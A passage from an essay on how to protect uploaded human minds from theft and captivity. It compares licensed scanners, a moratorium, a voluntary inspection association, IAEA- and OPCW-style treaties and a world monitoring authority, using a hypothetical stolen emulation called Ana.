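Someone has to scan a brain before anyone can copy it. As long as scanning takes a plant the size of a chip factory, governments could license a handful of plants without monitoring other computers. A licence could require proof that the person agreed to the scan, a record of every copy, and the destruction of working files. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's concern that disputes may arise over who owns a brain scan. A licence could settle this in advance by making the person scanned the owner.

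Stored scans would be fairly easy to guard. At 3.5 petabytes, Ana's scan would fill more than a hundred 30-terabyte drives, which a laboratory could keep in a vault with no network connection. If the laboratory encrypted the scan and split it between several vaults, one dishonest guard could not steal the whole scan alone.

This protection is weakest once people start living as software. Someone who wants to copy a running person can use their current state instead of a scan, and that state has to be on a working computer. Ana's technician, for example, never went near a scanner or a vault. Uranium is much easier to control this way because a thief can't turn one stolen kilogram into more, but can make any number of copies of a stolen person.

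Governments greatly reduced the number of places from which smallpox could escape by keeping only a few guarded stocks, but they overlooked at least one place. After doctors eradicated the disease, countries destroyed their samples or sent them away until only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

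Licensing would similarly reduce the number of different people at risk, which is worth doing even if it can't stop every theft. It would work best early on, when there are few scans and few plants. If scanning became cheap enough for an ordinary clinic, inspectors would have thousands of sites to visit, and each year's mistakes would add to the files already in circulation.

### A moratorium on uploading humans

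The only certain way to prevent the theft of digital people is not to create them. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial conscious experience or knowingly risks creating it. He also proposes a research programme to keep refining the ban, which could be ended early, extended, or replaced with rules about which kinds of experience people may create.

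*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the proposed moratorium is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. A ban on uploading humans would be narrower and easier to defend. The argument that an emulation would be conscious is stronger than the same argument for other machines. The rule would also be easier to state, because officials could recognise a scanned human brain without a theory of consciousness.

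A moratorium could also end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) proposes holding back non-medical brain implants until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind. For uploading, the condition might be that laws on digital personhood are in force and independent attackers have failed for several years to steal test files. This would give companies that want to sell uploading a reason to pay for better security.

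Another reason some people would support a moratorium is that half-finished emulation research could speed up dangerous AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this argument, but guesses that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to have the same effect soon. If so, governments could stop projects that aim at emulating people without stopping research on dementia or epilepsy.

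A ban on uploading would most harm people who hope to survive their own deaths that way. Those who died while the technology was ready but illegal would lose that chance, unless technicians could preserve their brains well enough to scan later. A country that refused to join the ban could gain a large economic lead if emulations proved as productive as Shulman expects.

A single researcher can also break a moratorium. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until there was evidence of safety and broad agreement. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced twin girls this way, and a court sent him to prison. Uploading would be much harder for a small team, at least while scanning needs an enormous facility. But if an uploaded person's file had already spread, imprisoning the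 researcher would not recover it.

Governments would therefore have to decide how to treat people who were created illegally. If the law treated an illegal emulation as contraband, the owner would have a strong reason to delete it before the police arrived, and the police might delete it too. It would be better to punish whoever made the emulation and give the emulation full rights from its first day. Ana's copy could then ask for help without risking deletion.

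### An association with surprise inspections

People could also organise protection themselves. One proposal, from an online discussion of cruelty to emulations, is an anti-torture association whose members would deal only with each other and accept random surprise inspections of their computers. The association would admit anyone willing to follow its rules and expel anyone who mistreats an emulation. It would use violence to stop everyone else from having the technology to make emulations.

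The first three rules could work well for businesses. A server company that opened its machines to inspectors could reassure nervous customers, and expulsion would hurt if most of its customers and suppliers belonged. If members made up 90% of the economy, a company outside could trade with only the remaining tenth, but if they made up 5%, it would lose little business. As a critic in the same discussion said, the association would do little good without a substantial consensus against torturing emulations.

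Another critic imagined applying the same rules to ordinary cruelty, with surprise visits to members' homes to check on their children, elderly relatives and pets, and did not expect many people to join soon. Someone answered that government is already such an association, except that people belong to it without opting in. The critic replied that the police need a reason to enter a home, whereas these inspectors could arrive at any moment. People might mind inspections of a company's servers less, particularly if the digital people running on those servers had asked for them.

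Ana's buyer would not join. To sell her work to members, he would have to hide where it came from, but if he wanted her for his own amusement, the first three rules would not affect him. The fourth rule is meant for people like him.

That rule makes the association much more like a state. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a private protection agency could become a state without anybody intending it, if it dominated a territory and stopped outsiders from enforcing justice in ways it considered too risky. Nozick thought the agency would owe those outsiders compensation, usually in the form of protection. The proposed association offers outsiders only the chance to join, and would use force against people who had hurt nobody but might be able to make an emulation. If it succeeded everywhere, it would become a world government, and people who had never joined would have no say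 in how it was run.

The fourth rule would turn the association from a useful form of certification into a government, which, like any other, would need courts, elections and limits on force.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can do

Countries already have inspection systems that work without a world government. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can enter nuclear plants because governments have agreed to admit them. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check those declarations with seals, cameras and samples. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programmes.

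After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly to check what Iraq declared. Governments then negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to see undeclared places, usually with a day's notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

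Inspectors have also caught cheating without being able to stop it. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspicious sites, and the agency reported this to the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

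The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has wider legal powers. Member countries finished destroying their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, in 2023, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can also demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. No member had used this power by 2025, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

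The rules for such an inspection are reasonable in a search for nerve gas, but they would make a search for a digital person like Ana pointless. The country under inspection can keep inspectors waiting for up to 108 hours after they arrive. A captive running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through more than twelve years in that time. The country may also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect its secrets.

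Small amounts of a chemical weapon are hard for the OPCW to find. In September 2017 it announced that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors looking for a stolen digital person would have the same difficulty, and the thief could also make copies.

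Neither organisation has an army or a police force. Their members can suspend a country's privileges, as the OPCW's members did to Syria in 2021 after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Serious cases go to the Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action, even to protect itself or an ally. Some governments then act alone. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined nine days later, and Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors.

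Countries can also leave these treaties. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that landmine treaties had been about as effective as a good treaty could be, although a significant number of countries had not joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Governments facing a dangerous rival might likewise abandon limits on emulations.

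### Whether an agency for computers would be a world government

An agency with the IAEA's powers would not be a world government. It could not pass laws, arrest anyone or enter a country that had never joined, and members could leave. It also would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since any great power could defy it. It would have to rely on its members to prosecute Ana's buyer, as the OPCW relies on its members to prosecute people who make chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make that a crime under its own law.

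This arrangement would help Ana if the buyer lived in a member country with honest police. Inspectors tracking chips might notice 20,000 in a building that had declared none, and could ask the local police to search it. If the government was protecting the buyer, other members could impose sanctions. If he lived in a country that had refused to join, the agency could do nothing to him directly, and the members would have to choose between leaving Ana there and using force.

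Each power that members added to close such gaps would make the agency more like a world government. It would be a large step to let the agency enter buildings without the host's permission, switch off computers, or enforce the rules on countries that had never agreed to them. If members could no longer leave or overrule the agency, and it could enforce its decisions on all of them, it would be a world government. Governments could stop well before that point, but they would have to accept that the agency could not reach some stolen people.

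### Comparing the options

The table gives a rough judgement of each protection on its own, with the world authority for comparison.

| Protection | Coverage | Intrusion | Effect on Ana's stolen copy | Damage if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | Servers whose owners obey the law | Low | Makes her captivity a crime | Abuse continues where courts are weak |
| Secure computers and files | People whose servers use it | Very low | Could make her file useless | Thieves can copy people freely |
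| Licensed scanners and guarded scans | New uploads and stored files | Low | None, since she was already running | A few people's files spread |
| Moratorium | Everyone, while it holds | Low for most people, high for researchers | She would never have existed | Illegal emulations may have no rights |
| Association without force | Members | Moderate, but voluntary | Makes her work harder to sell | Members trust a false certificate |
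| Inspection treaty | Countries that join | Moderate, mostly at large sites | Helps if her captor's government cooperates | Cheats gain an advantage |
| World monitoring authority | Everyone | High | Best chance of finding her | Possibly a permanent tyranny |

The milder protections can make up for one another's weaknesses. Secure files reduce thefts, and rights make it a crime to exploit the people whom thieves still copy. A treaty can bring those rights to more countries. A moratorium could give governments time to set all this up. Most of these measures would also let other countries keep protecting people if one government turned bad.

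Together, these protections are weakest against a wealthy captor in an uncooperative country. There may be very few such captors at first, because renting 20,000 H100s costs about $350 million a year. If the hardware for one digital person becomes as cheap as a car, there could be thousands of captors. The case for monitoring more computers would then be stronger, but the monitoring would also be more intrusive.

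Suppose that the milder protections leave 100,000 digital people in captivity, out of a population of ten billion. A world authority would free them all, but if somebody captured it, all ten billion would live under a tyranny for 20 years on average. Counting a year under tyranny as equal to a year in captivity, the authority does more harm than good if its yearly chance of capture is above

100,000 ÷ (10 billion × 20) = 0.00005%,

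or one in two million. No government has ever been that safe. A year of torture is much worse than a year under most tyrannies, but even if it is a thousand times as bad, the limit rises only to one in 2,000, and permanent tyranny would make the comparison far worse for the authority.

The result changes if the milder protections fail on a large scale. If competition between countries left a billion digital people in conditions as bad as captivity, the limit would be one in 200 a year even if the two kinds of year count equally. The case for a world authority is therefore weak if it rests on a few stolen copies like Ana's, and much stronger if an economy mistreats a large share of its population. A treaty between the largest powers would be the milder protection most likely to prevent that mistreatment.
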